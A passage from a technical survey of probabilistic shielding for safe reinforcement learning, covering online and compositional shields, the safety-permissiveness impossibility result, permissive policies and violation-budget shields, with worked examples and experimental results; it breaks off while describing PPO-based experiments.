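A shield computed in advance covers many states that the agent will never visit. Online shielding computes risks during the run, and only for upcoming decisions. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) described the idea, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* developed it further. Online shielding suits agents that don't have to decide at every step. For example, a service robot driving down a corridor has nothing to decide until it reaches the end, which leaves time to compute the risks of its next decision.

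The test case was a two-player version of Snake in which each player steers a snake through corridors and chooses a direction only at crossings. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the shield builds a small MDP that covers the time until the next crossing and a fixed number of steps after it. Until the crossing, only the opponent makes choices, and a behaviour model supplies their probabilities. For each choice the agent could make at the crossing, the shield computes the lowest collision risk achievable afterwards. Every state in this MDP includes the number of steps since the start, so the model has no loops. One backward pass therefore gives the values, as in the three-stage chain, and no stopping rule is needed.

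The resulting risk is an average over the places where the opponent might be when the agent arrives. Suppose the opponent enters the left-hand corridor with probability 0.1, and the agent is certain to collide with it by going left too. Going left then has a risk of 0.1, so a shield with a limit of 0.2 allows it, even when the opponent has gone left. The method therefore recomputes the risks after each of the opponent's decisions if there is enough time. Risks of zero don't need recomputing, because those choices are safe wherever the opponent goes.

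The time to compute a shield depends mainly on the horizon. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports the average and maximum times over 200 shield computations for horizons between 10 and 29 steps. Up to 17 steps, every computation took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was still under a second, but the slowest took about three seconds. Close to 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds and the slowest computations took minutes. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, but lengthening the snakes from 10 to 15 made little difference. Each additional snake multiplies the worst-case number of states.

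For comparison, the paper cites the roughly six hours it took to compute the offline Pac-Man shield with a horizon of 10. The two figures measure different things, since the six hours produced a table for the whole maze that the agent can reuse without limit. At one second per decision, online shielding reaches six hours of computing after 21,600 decisions. Online shielding has the clearest advantage when the environment is so large or changes so often that most of the table would go unused.

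Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computation time, so the agent may reach a crossing before the computation finishes. The method therefore needs a safe way to wait, which a warehouse robot usually has but an aeroplane does not. The paper recommends the method when the average time between decisions is longer than the average computation time. Even then, some computations would finish late. With a horizon of 20 and one second per corridor, the slowest would miss the deadline by two seconds. An agent that has to decide at every step has almost no time to compute a shield. Heck and colleagues also construct some of their shields online, and these must account for the run's history as well as the current state.

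Sampling can replace the exact computation when even the small models are too large. *RECREG* estimates the risk of a fixed backup policy by simulating runs in a learned model. To get within ε of the model's true value with a probability of at least 1 − α, it needs

m ≥ ln(2/α) / (2ε²)

simulated runs. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 runs, however many states the model has. The method gives the risk of one policy, whereas V_min is a minimum over all policies. For a shield this is acceptable, because the backup policy's risk cannot be lower than V_min. Apart from the sampling error, the shield can therefore only be too strict.

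### Tools

Researchers in this field mostly use three programs. PRISM is a probabilistic model checker whose modelling language has become a common input format. Storm, another probabilistic model checker, is written in C++ and also reads PRISM models. Tempest extends Storm with shields. *TEMPEST* (2021) describes how it computes pre-shields and post-shields, and how it handles stochastic games, in which an opponent makes some choices and chance decides others.

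Until recently, using Tempest for reinforcement learning meant parsing its output by hand, because most learning software is written in Python. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents tempestpy, a Python library that removes this step. The user supplies a PRISM model, a safety query and a threshold. A typical query is for the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps, with a threshold of 0.05. The library computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then restricts the agent's choices at each step. The user must also write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the safety-relevant model. For a family of grid worlds, the library generates the PRISM model automatically and the user doesn't need to write this function.

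Tempestpy can also treat other agents as opponents who make the worst possible choices. This avoids the zone counts and their assumptions, but it makes the shield more cautious. Pranger and Könighofer added algorithms for these games that control numerical error, and they write that the resulting shield provably enforces the threshold. Because it is a θ-shield, this guarantee applies to the risk of each action but not to the risk of a whole run.

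Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that the Tempest library can compute shields only for small state spaces because it lists every state individually. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states in compressed form.

The finished shield table can also be too large. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool for systems with continuous quantities such as speed and temperature, where a fine grid produces very large shields. The tool stores the shield as a decision tree and converts it into a smaller tree that encodes exactly the same decisions, so the compression does not reduce safety.

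### Building a shield from parts

The largest savings in recent work come from not building the joint model. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) compute a separate shield for each agent. Their main example is a line of cars in which each car must stay more than 0 and less than 200 metres behind the one in front. The lead car moves at random, and the others each choose their acceleration once a second.

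Only the rearmost car can have a shield that guarantees safety by itself. Any other car could be hit from behind, and after a crash it can no longer control its distance to the car ahead. The shields therefore build on each other, starting from the back. The rearmost car's shield guarantees that it will not hit the car ahead. The next car's shield assumes this guarantee and provides the same one to the car in front of it, and so on up the line. The fixed order prevents circular reasoning, in which two shields would each be safe only if the other one were. The cars don't need to communicate while driving.

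The computation of a joint shield for three cars was stopped after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. When the maximum distance was cut from 200 to 50 metres, the joint shield took 78 minutes to compute and the separate shields took 3 seconds. At the full 200 metres, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and the same shield worked for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. In a second example with a network of ten chemical production units, the separate shields took less than a second.

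Brorholt and colleagues wrote the promises by hand and describe finding suitable ones as an art. Separate shields can also prevent agents from cooperating well. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the combination of two 1s is unsafe. If each shield must ensure safety whatever the other agent does, both agents must always choose 0, even if the team would get the highest reward when the first agent chooses 1. If the second agent promises to choose 0, the first agent can safely choose 1.

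This method checks a whole set of promises at once, so agents can rely on each other without a fixed order. The check uses a product of the environment model with an automaton for each promise. During training, a learning algorithm searches a library of sets that have already passed the check and picks the one that earns the most reward. The method recovers useful behaviour that separate shields lose, but it still needs a model of the whole environment that is small enough to check.

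A single agent's problem can also be split up, for example by dividing a map into regions. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) does this for agents that cannot see exactly which state they are in. Such an agent has to track the set of states it might be in, and n states have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets, so even a few hundred states can be too many. Each region gets its own shield, computed as if the task ended when the agent left the region. The next region's shield has to cover every way the agent might enter.

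On a grid with 101 states, splitting cut the computation from 598 seconds to 55. On one with 401 states, the computation took 1,605 seconds with splitting and timed out without it. On the smallest grid, with 37 states, splitting was slower, taking 2 seconds instead of 1. Carr and colleagues say their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than those handled before. The state counts listed with the computation times show a smaller gain. In each of the four test environments, the largest version with a known state count that the method solved with splitting had between 1.6 and 5 times as many states as the largest it solved without splitting.

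All three compositional methods aim for zero risk, which makes the parts easy to combine because the whole never fails if no part does. Small nonzero risks can add up: if each of nine cars had a 1% chance of causing a crash during a journey, the chance of a crash somewhere in the line could be as high as 9%. To keep the total at 1%, a designer would have to divide that 1% among the cars before computing any of their shields.

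## Can a shield limit total risk without blocking safe behaviour?

The δ-shield and the θ-shield check each action separately, so the total risk of a run can exceed the safety threshold. The rule that assumes the worst later choices prevents this, but it also blocks some safe policies. Heck and colleagues proved that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model in which every shield either lets some policy exceed the threshold or interferes with a policy that meets it.

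When the threshold is zero, the classical shield avoids this trade-off because it is sound and never interferes with a safe policy. Heck and colleagues call these properties strong safety and strong permissiveness. Their shields can use the whole history of a run, so the impossibility doesn't come from a lack of memory.

### Why no shield can have both properties

The proof uses only five states. A fair coin sends the agent to a heads state or a tails state. In each, a safe action ends the run without harm and a fatal action leads to a bad state with certainty. The threshold is p = 0.5. A policy that picks the fatal action in only one of the two states, whether heads or tails, has a violation probability of 0.5, so it is safe. A policy that picks the fatal action in both states has a violation probability of 1.

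Suppose a shield has strong safety. It must then change the doubly fatal policy's choice in at least one state, say heads. Now let the agent follow the policy that is fatal at heads and safe at tails. When the coin lands heads, the shield receives the same history and proposed action as before, so it changes the choice again. But this policy met the threshold, so the shield does not have strong permissiveness. The same argument applies if the shield changes the choice at tails.

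Adding a random step before the coin flip extends the proof to other thresholds. For p = 0.1, this step could lead to a bad state with probability 0.05, to the coin flip with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a safe end. The total risk is at most 0.1 exactly when the risk from the coin flip onwards is at most 0.5.

The conflict arises because the violation probability sums the risk over all branches, while a shield observes only one. Whether the fatal action at heads is acceptable depends on what the agent would have done at tails, and the shield cannot determine this from what happens after the coin lands heads. A threshold of zero avoids the problem because every branch must then have zero risk, regardless of the others.

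If a program could query the agent's policy in both states before the run, it could add up the two risks, but it would be checking only that policy. A shield has to work for any policy, including one its designers cannot inspect.

### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

A shield can instead make assumptions about the branches where it lacks information. Heck and colleagues define an optimistic shield, which assumes the agent would have made the safest choices there, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes the most dangerous ones. Both keep a running total along the observed path.

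The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk, which measures how much riskier the agent's choices were than the safest ones:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(h_k) · (r(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k))

The sum runs over all decisions so far, including the one the agent now proposes. Pr(h_k) is the probability of the path up to decision k, d_k is the agent's choice in state s_k, and r(s_k, d_k) is the risk of that choice, averaged over actions if the agent randomises. The optimistic shield allows the proposed choice if the incurred risk is at most p − V_min(start).

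The pessimistic shield adds up the incurred safety, which measures how much safer the choices were than the most dangerous ones:

incurred safety = Σ Pr(h_k) · (V_max(s_k) − R(s_k, d_k))

Here R is the worst-case risk of a choice, computed with V_max instead of V_min for the next states. The pessimistic shield allows the choice if the incurred safety is at least V_max(start) − p. When either shield rejects a choice, it restricts the agent to the safest actions.

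Heck and colleagues apply both shields to the three-stage chain, where the lowest and highest risks from the start are 0.1 and 0.271, with p = 0.2. Suppose the agent picks the careful and the risky action at stage 1 with probability 0.5 each. The average risk is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.19 = 0.145, so the incurred risk is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. This is below the limit of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the choice. The average worst-case risk is 0.5 × 0.19 + 0.5 × 0.271 = 0.2305, so the incurred safety is 0.271 − 0.2305 = 0.0405. This is below the required 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks the choice.

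In this chain, the optimistic shield enforces the threshold for agents that don't randomise. A risky action at stage 1 carries a risk of 0.09. Another at stage 2 would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, for a total of 0.171, so the shield blocks it. The shield therefore permits a risky action at either stage but not at both, which no value of δ achieved.

The optimistic shield fails when randomisation creates a second branch. After the even choice at stage 1, the agent reaches stage 2 by the careful route with probability 0.5 and by the risky route with probability 0.45. If it always takes the risky action at stage 2, the incurred risk is 0.045 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09 on the careful route and 0.045 + 0.45 × 0.09 = 0.0855 on the risky one. Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the action on both routes, but the agent's violation probability is 0.2305. The shield has let the agent use the same remaining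 allowance twice, once on each branch. A violation budget avoids this by dividing the allowance among the branches before one is selected at random.

The pessimistic shield never lets total risk exceed the threshold, but it can block safe policies. In the chain, it allows agents that don't randomise the same actions as the worst-case rule with a limit of 0.2. A careful first action yields an incurred safety of 0.081, which is enough to permit a risky action at stage 2. A risky first action yields none, so the shield blocks a second one.

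The optimistic shield has strong permissiveness but only weak safety, meaning that the choices it has allowed on the current path are always consistent with some safe policy. The pessimistic shield has strong safety but only weak permissiveness, meaning that it intervenes only if the choices on the current path are consistent with some unsafe policy. The δ-shield has neither weak property in general.

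In experiments, both shields were close to useless. The pessimistic shield allowed about the same share of choices as the classical shield in every test. The optimistic shield barely restrained an agent that acted at random in the slippery corridor. With a threshold of 0.05, the agent's violation probability was 0.731 with the shield and 0.733 without it. The factor Pr(h_k) helps to explain both results. It shrinks with each random event, so later choices on any single path add little to either total. The incurred risk therefore seldom reaches its limit, and the incurred safety seldom reaches the required level.

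### Saturated shields

In the coin-flip example, the pessimistic shield blocks the fatal action in both states, which is stricter than necessary. A shield that allows it at heads and blocks it at tails keeps the violation probability at 0.5 or below. Allowing any further policy would make this shield unsafe. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield with this property saturated.

A model usually has many saturated shields. For example, a shield that allows the fatal action only at heads is saturated, and so is one that allows it only at tails. For agents that randomise, a saturated shield can cap the probability of the fatal action at 0.3 at heads and 0.7 at tails, or at any other pair of limits that add up to 1. None of these shields allows everything another allows and more, so the designer has to choose which safe behaviour to give up.

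Every MDP has a saturated shield for every achievable threshold, although the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding one. The optimistic shield allows a choice if at least one saturated shield does, so it combines choices that are safe separately but not together. The pessimistic shield allows only choices that every saturated shield allows. Heck and colleagues conjecture that it allows all such choices, but have not proved it.

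### Building a shield from logged choices

A practical way to get close to a saturated shield is to start with one that permits only the safest actions and loosen it step by step. The algorithm takes a log of the agent's behaviour, in which each entry pairs a history with the choice the agent proposed after it. For each entry, the algorithm tentatively allows the choice, together with the earlier choices needed to reach it, and computes the highest violation probability that any policy could have under the loosened shield. It keeps the change if this probability is at most p and discards it otherwise.

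The computation works backwards through the recorded histories. At each one, it compares the safest default with the recorded choices that the shield allows, and takes the largest risk among them. Outside the log, the risk is V_min, because the shield permits only the safest actions there.

In the chain with p = 0.2, suppose the log contains a risky action at stage 1, a risky action at stage 2 after a careful one, and a risky action at stage 2 after a risky one. The first two entries keep the worst case at 0.19, so the algorithm accepts them. The third would raise it to 0.271, so the algorithm rejects it. The finished shield allows every safe policy that doesn't randomise.

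The order of the log affects which actions the shield allows. In the coin-flip example, it allows whichever fatal action comes first and permanently rejects the other. An early entry of little use to the agent can therefore keep the shield from allowing a valuable one later. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the log with another shield first. Whatever the order, the finished shield makes the same decision on every logged choice as some saturated shield would.

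The log can also grow while the agent is running. The online version starts with only the safest actions and records what the agent proposes during each episode (one run from start to finish). After the episode, it adds the proposals that pass the safety check. The shield therefore always blocks a new choice the first time and can allow it from the next episode onwards.

Updating the shield immediately would avoid this delay but would be unsafe. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent proposes the fatal action. A shield that allows this action only at heads is safe, so an immediate update would let it through. The same reasoning would let it through at tails. The agent therefore takes the fatal action whichever way the coin lands, and its violation probability is 1. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but the coin determines which one the agent gets. Updating only between episodes fixes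 the shield before the coin flip, so its worst case covers both outcomes.

### Results in four models

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the slippery corridor (15 states), the power-management task (797 states), and a small and a large drone-delivery task (1,859 and about 87,000 states). In each model, they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid agent trained to prefer safe choices, and an agent that chose at random. They tested each agent with three thresholds per model, for a total of 36 combinations. The offline shield used a log of one million steps.

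The table shows the violation probability and the share of the agent's choices that each shield allowed for some of these combinations. The memoryless shield is a version of the offline shield that decides based only on the current state.

| Model, agent and threshold | No shield | Classical | Additive | Online | Offline | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management, greedy, 0.01 | 0.479 | 0 / 77.1% | 0.479 / ≈100% | 0.010 / 79.0% | 0.010 / 79.2% | 0.009 / 79.4% |
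| Power management, greedy, 0.2 | 0.479 | 0 / 77.1% | 0.479 / ≈100% | 0.062 / 87.0% | 0.097 / 90.8% | 0.155 / 92.4% |
| Corridor, greedy, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 / 2.0% | 0 / 2.0% | 0.100 / 20.4% | 0.100 / 20.2% | 0 / 2.0% |
| Small drone task, random, 0.2 | 0.962 | 0 / 72.2% | 0.052 / 83.9% | 0 / 72.2% | 0 / 72.2% | 0.027 / 81.2% |
| Large drone task, greedy, 0.05 | 0.912 | 0 / 16.0% | 0 / 16.0% | 0.050 / 24.7% | 0.050 / 25.6% | 0 / 16.0% |
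| Large drone task, greedy, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16.0% | 0.139 / 91.5% | 0.197 / 73.3% | 0.200 / 74.3% | 0 / 16.0% |

In the power-management task, the additive δ-shield had no effect on the greedy agent, while the online shield held the agent's violation probability to 0.010 at a threshold of 0.01. The additive shield exceeded the threshold in 12 of the 36 combinations. The online, offline and memoryless shields always met the threshold, and they usually allowed more choices than the other shields that met it. The improvement over the classical shield was sometimes small, such as about two percentage points for the greedy agent in the power-management task at the strictest threshold.

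The additive shield occasionally met the threshold while allowing more choices than the offline shield. With the greedy agent in the large drone task and a threshold of 0.2, it allowed 91.5% of choices at a violation probability of 0.139, compared with 74.3% of choices for the offline shield. But the additive rule does not guarantee this result, so a designer would have to check it separately for every agent.

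The online figures are less reliable than the offline ones. Heck and colleagues calculated the offline figures exactly by model checking, but estimated the online figures from simulated episodes of 50 steps, which can miss later accidents. In the small drone task, for example, the optimistic shield allowed the random agent almost every choice, yet the simulated violation probability was only about 0.27, far below the 0.962 calculated for the same agent without a shield. The offline shield's exact figure of 0.010 in the power-management task is therefore stronger evidence than the online shield's matching estimate.

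The shields were fast enough for these tasks. On one processor core, the online shield handled about 700 to 1,800 decisions per second, including simulation time, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the classical shield. Longer episodes slow the online shield because each update has more histories to process. In the small drone task, its speed fell from about 2,200 decisions per second with 10-step episodes to about 300 with 200-step episodes. The online and offline shields added 40 to 432 megabytes of memory, and the classical shield added at most 10.5. In most cases, the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 logged steps.

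### What a shield loses without memory

A shield that tracks the full history learns slowly because it treats two visits to the same state as different situations if the agent arrived by different routes. The random agent in the small drone task rarely repeats a route, which probably explains why the offline shield did no better than the classical one there. The memoryless shield can apply what it has accepted in a state to every later visit, and it allowed 81.2% of choices instead of 72.2%. It can also take up much less space, needing 26.5 megabytes in the power-management task compared with 391 for the offline shield.

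However, a memoryless shield must block some combinations of actions that a shield with memory can allow. In the chain with p = 0.2, it can allow the risky action at stage 1 or at stage 2, but not at both, because it cannot check at stage 2 whether the agent has already taken a risk. In the corridor with a threshold of 0.1, the memoryless shield allowed the greedy agent only 2% of its choices, compared with 20.2% for the offline shield. Heck and colleagues outline a compromise in which the shield remembers only the last few steps.

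### Permissive policies

For agents that don't randomise, a memoryless shield is essentially a permissive policy, which researchers studied before the term "shield" became common in reinforcement learning. A permissive policy picks a set of actions in each state instead of just one, and it is safe if every policy that chooses only from these sets meets the threshold.

*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives an early example of the conflict between safety and permissiveness. The agent chooses between actions a and b in one state and between c and d in another, and the threshold for the violation probability is 0.3. Only the combination of a and c is unsafe, with a probability of 0.36. The other three combinations are safe, but a permissive policy that includes all three has to allow all four actions, so it also allows a with c. Junges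 and colleagues note that memory could in theory prevent such conflicts. Memory does not help in the coin-flip example, because the conflicting choices lie on branches that never occur in the same run.

One could instead list the forbidden combinations, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of states. Junges and colleagues show this with a row of n states that leads towards a bad state. In each state, one action always moves the agent onwards, and the other does so with probability one half and otherwise ends the run safely. The risk threshold can be set so that the agent may take the first action only in fewer than half of the states. Each choice of exactly half the states is then a separate forbidden combination. There are 6 such combinations for 4 states and 184,756 for 20.

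They therefore compute one safe permissive policy at a time. For each state s and action a, a yes-or-no variable y(s, a) records whether the policy allows a in s, and a number x(s) bounds the highest risk from s. A solver has to satisfy four conditions:

- x(start) ≤ p.
- Each state has at least one allowed action.
- x(s) = 1 for every bad state s.
- If y(s, a) is "yes", then x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′).

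The last condition makes x(s) at least as large as the risk of every allowed action, assuming the agent makes the worst allowed choices later. This is less strict than the worst-case rule based on V_max, which also counts later actions that the shield would block.

Many permissive policies satisfy these conditions, but some are much more useful than others. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) ranks them by assigning a penalty to each blocked action. A static penalty is the sum of these penalties over all states. A dynamic penalty is the expected sum during a run, in the worst case over the allowed policies, so a state that the agent is unlikely to reach counts for little. Junges and colleagues observed that a solver that maximises the number of allowed actions often confines the agent to a small part of the model and then allows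 everything in the part it cannot reach. With dynamic penalties, allowing those unreachable actions does not improve a policy's ranking.

Dräger and colleagues proved that finding the best permissive policy is NP-hard with either kind of penalty, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A variant of the coin-flip example shows why the problem is difficult. Suppose a random first step leads to one of three states with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each state has a safe and a fatal action, and p = 0.5. The shield can allow the fatal action in the first state, or in both of the others, but not in all three. Which is better depends on the penalties for blocking. With many states, this becomes the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items into a bag of limited size, which Dräger and colleagues base their proof on.

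A permissive policy can also draw its set of allowed actions at random on each visit to a state. Such policies can achieve lower penalties, but there may be no best one. Suppose an agent can either stay where it is or leave, and the specification requires it to leave eventually. Blocking "stay" with any positive probability is enough, because the agent then has to leave sooner or later. A smaller probability always gives a smaller static penalty, but a probability of zero lets the agent stay forever.

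Dräger and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming to find good permissive policies. This method optimises a linear score over variables, some of which must be whole numbers. The solver produces a series of increasingly permissive solutions. Each one is safe, so an engineer who runs out of time can stop early and lose only permissiveness.

Huynh, Parker and Feng (2025), in *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs*, extended this approach to models that give only a range for each transition probability. In their experiments, the number of states was a poor guide to computing time. An obstacle-navigation model with 113,036 states took 3.2 seconds with the faster of their two methods, while a vehicle-navigation model with 567 states took 2,565 seconds. The larger model had only 113,124 state-action pairs, so almost every state offered a single action and there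 was little for the solver to decide. The smaller model had 1,543 pairs, an average of about 2.7 actions per state.

Heck and colleagues avoid the hard search by not looking for the best score. Their construction resembles packing the bag in the order the items arrive and leaving out any that no longer fit. This is much easier than finding the most valuable selection, and it favours behaviour that the agent has proposed. However, an early item can take the space of several better ones.

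## How does a violation budget keep total risk within its limit?

A shield that bases its decisions only on the history cannot be both sound and fully permissive, because the history doesn't include how much risk the agent would have taken on other branches. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) avoids this problem by making the agent divide its permitted risk among the possible branches before chance selects one. The agent carries a violation budget, which is the probability of violation still allowed from the current point of the run. The 2025 paper calls this a "safety level". The term "violation budget" comes from *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), which extends the method to uncertain transition probabilities. This section assumes the probabilities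 are known.

### A budget for every next state

The shield works on an extended model whose states are pairs (s, b), where s is a state of the MDP and b is the remaining budget. A run starts with b = p. At each step the agent chooses a distribution d over actions and also assigns a budget b(s′) to every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the choice if the expected next budget is no larger than the current one:

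Σ d(a) · P(s, a, s′) · b(s′) ≤ b

where the sum runs over all actions a and next states s′. Chance then picks the next state, and the agent continues with the budget it assigned to that state. A bad state must always get a budget of 1, so an action that leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 uses up 0.1 of the budget.

In the three-stage chain with p = 0.2, suppose the agent takes the risky action at stage 1. It reaches the bad state with probability 0.1 and stage 2 with probability 0.9, where it has some budget b₂. The check requires 0.1 + 0.9 · b₂ ≤ 0.2, so b₂ is at most 0.111. At stage 2, the agent must reserve at least 0.1 for the unavoidable hazard at stage 3. If it takes the risky action with probability x, the expected next budget is at least 0.1 + 0.09x, so x can be at most about 0.12. If the agent is careful at stage 1, it keeps the full budget of 0.2 and may take the risky action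 with probability 1 at stage 2.

| Choice at stage 1 | Largest budget at stage 2 | Highest probability of "risky" at stage 2 | Resulting total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| Each with probability 0.5 | 0.158 | 0.64 | 0.2 |
| Risky | 0.111 | 0.12 | 0.2 |

With the even mix, the optimistic shield let the violation probability reach 0.2305. The budget prevents this because the agent has only 0.2 to divide between the two routes. In the 2025 construction, both routes to stage 2 get the same budget within a single choice. The 2026 version also lets the budget depend on the action. The agent could then assign 0.19 after the careful action, which permits a second-stage risk outright, and 0.122 after the risky action, which permits one with probability 0.25.

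### The minimum budget for each state

Without a lower limit on budgets, the agent could assign zero to a dangerous state and spend the savings elsewhere. If the run then reached the dangerous state, no action would fit the budget. Each budget must therefore be at least β(s′), where β is an inductive value function. This is a function with values between 0 and 1 that equals 1 in every bad state and satisfies, in every other state,

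min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′) ≤ β(s)

V_min meets this condition with equality, and every function that meets it is at least as large as V_min. The condition ensures that the agent always has an allowed action. In any state s, the action that attains the minimum, combined with the budgets β(s′) for the next states, requires a budget of at most β(s), and the agent always has at least β(s).

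An upper bound on the lowest risk is not enough by itself. Suppose an engineer uses upper bounds of 0.1, 0.12 and 0.1 for the three stages of the chain. All three are valid, since the true lowest risk is 0.1. But an agent that starts with a budget of 0.1 must assign at least 0.12 to stage 2, so the shield rejects both actions. Raising the bound for stage 1 to 0.12 fixes the problem.

Ordinary value iteration can stop below V_min, and its result then fails the inductive condition. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore computed β with interval iteration, a sound variant of value iteration.

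### Why the total risk stays within p

Let f_n(s, b) be the probability that a run from s with budget b reaches a bad state within n steps, under some policy that passes the shield's check at every step. The proof uses induction on n to show that f_n(s, b) ≤ b for every n.

Let f_n(s, b) be the probability of reaching a bad state within n steps from state s with budget b. We show by induction that f_n(s, b) is at most b. For n = 0, the probability is 1 if s is bad and 0 otherwise. The claim holds because a bad state has a budget of 1 and no budget is negative. Now suppose the claim holds for n. If s isn't bad, f_{n+1}(s, b) is the average of f_n(s′, b(s′)) over the next states s′. Each term is at most b(s′), and the shield has checked that the average of the b(s′) is at most b, so the claim holds for n + 1. As n grows, f_n approaches the probability of ever reaching a bad state, so this probability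 is also at most b. The run starts with b = p, so its total probability of a violation is at most p.

The 2025 theorem covers policies that depend only on the current state and budget. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends it to policies that use the full history. The proof treats the budget as a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The budget starts at p, so its expected value never exceeds p. Because the budget equals 1 when a violation occurs, the probability of a violation can't exceed p either.

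Neither proof depends on how well the agent has learned, so the limit applies in the first training episode, when a neural network's choices are close to random, as well as after training.

### Which safe policies remain available

An agent can follow a safe policy under this shield by assigning each next state the policy's violation probability from that state. These probabilities average to the policy's current violation probability, so the choice passes the check. The 2026 paper proves that every safe policy is available in this way if β equals V_min. The 2025 paper proves that, in this case, the best policy in the extended model earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original model.

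This is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues because their shields receive only the history and the proposed choice. In their coin-flip example with p = 0.5, an agent with a budget must assign part of it to each outcome before the coin lands. It can assign 1 to heads and 0 to tails and then take the fatal action only at heads, or do the reverse. It can also assign 0.3 and 0.7 and take the fatal action with those probabilities. A policy that takes the fatal action at both heads and tails has no acceptable assignment, since it would need a budget of 1 in each state.

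The agent has to supply the budgets, but a finished controller that outputs only actions doesn't supply them. An engineer could add a fixed rule for dividing the budget, but the shield would then again depend only on the history and the proposed choices, so the theorem would apply. For example, a rule that splits the budget evenly gives 0.5 to each side of the coin, so it blocks the safe policy that is fatal only at heads.

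If β is larger than V_min, the shield loses a little permissiveness. Let e be the largest overestimate in any state. The 2026 paper shows that the agent can still copy any safe policy, except that at the start it must switch to a fallback policy based on β with probability

e / (e + p − β(start))

With e = 0.001 and β(start) = 0.101, this is 1% when p = 0.2 and 50% when p = 0.102. A small error in β therefore matters most when the threshold is barely achievable. The result requires β(start) to be strictly below p.

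Using a safety-relevant model can also remove safe policies. The heads and tails states offer the same actions with the same risks, so such a model could merge them. The merged state has a single budget of 0.5, so the agent can no longer reserve the whole allowance for heads. The guarantee on total risk still holds. To keep every safe policy available, the 2026 paper requires each history in the smaller model to correspond to only one history in the full model. Dropping the dots from Pac-Man can meet this condition, because the route so far determines which dots are left.

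### The cost of carrying a budget

The budget is a continuous number, so the extended model has infinitely many states even if the original has only a few. The agent's choices are also more complicated, because it must choose both a distribution over actions and a budget for each possible next state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that the larger model may slow learning.

Once the agent has assigned the next budgets, each action has a fixed expected next budget. The shield accepts any distribution over actions for which the average of these values is at most b. The accepted distributions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. The agent needs to choose only among the corners, because every other accepted distribution is a random mixture of them.

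Each corner is either a single action whose risk is within the budget or a two-action mixture whose expected risk equals the budget. Suppose three actions have risks of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, and the budget is 0.2. The corners are then the first action alone, the second alone, a mixture that takes the third with probability 0.6 and the first otherwise, and a mixture that takes the third with probability one third and the second otherwise.

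The number of corners changes with the budget, but a neural network usually has a fixed number of outputs. The 2025 implementation therefore has the network choose an ordered pair of actions. If the budget covers the first action, the agent takes it. If the budget covers only the second, the agent mixes the two, using the first as often as the budget allows. If the budget covers neither, the program uses a weighted average of the corners, with more weight on those closest to the chosen pair. This makes the result change fairly smoothly with the budget, which helps keep learning stable.

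The 2026 implementation computes the next budgets automatically. It sets each next state's budget to β plus a margin, capped at 1. The margin is the same for every next state and as large as the current budget allows. After a risky first action in the chain, this gives stage 2 the full 0.111. In the coin-flip example, however, the even split blocks a safe policy. The implementation is sound, but it doesn't keep every safe policy available, whereas the theorem guarantees this for freely chosen budgets.

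### Experiments with known probabilities

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield in six environments. The table gives the number of states used for each one and the limit on the violation probability.

| Environment | States | Steps per episode | Training steps | Limit p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 40 | 25,000 | 0.001 |
| Colour bomb, version 1 | 81 | 100 | 25,000 | 0.05 |
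| Colour bomb, version 2 | 900 | 250 | 100,000 | 0.05 |
| Bridge crossing, version 1 | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 0.01 |
| Bridge crossing, version 2 | 400 | 600 | 200,000 | 0.01 |
| Pac-Man | about 100,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 0.01 |

In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty while using the fast download option in at most half the steps. In the colour-bomb and bridge tasks, it crosses a grid to reach a goal while avoiding bombs or lava, and its moves sometimes go in a random direction. In Pac-Man, it collects coins and avoids one ghost.

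The experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. They compared shielded PPO, unshielded PPO, and two methods meant to train a policy to stay within the safety limit. PPO-Lagrangian adds an adjustable penalty for violations, while constrained policy optimization (CPO) uses local estimates of violations to restrict each update.

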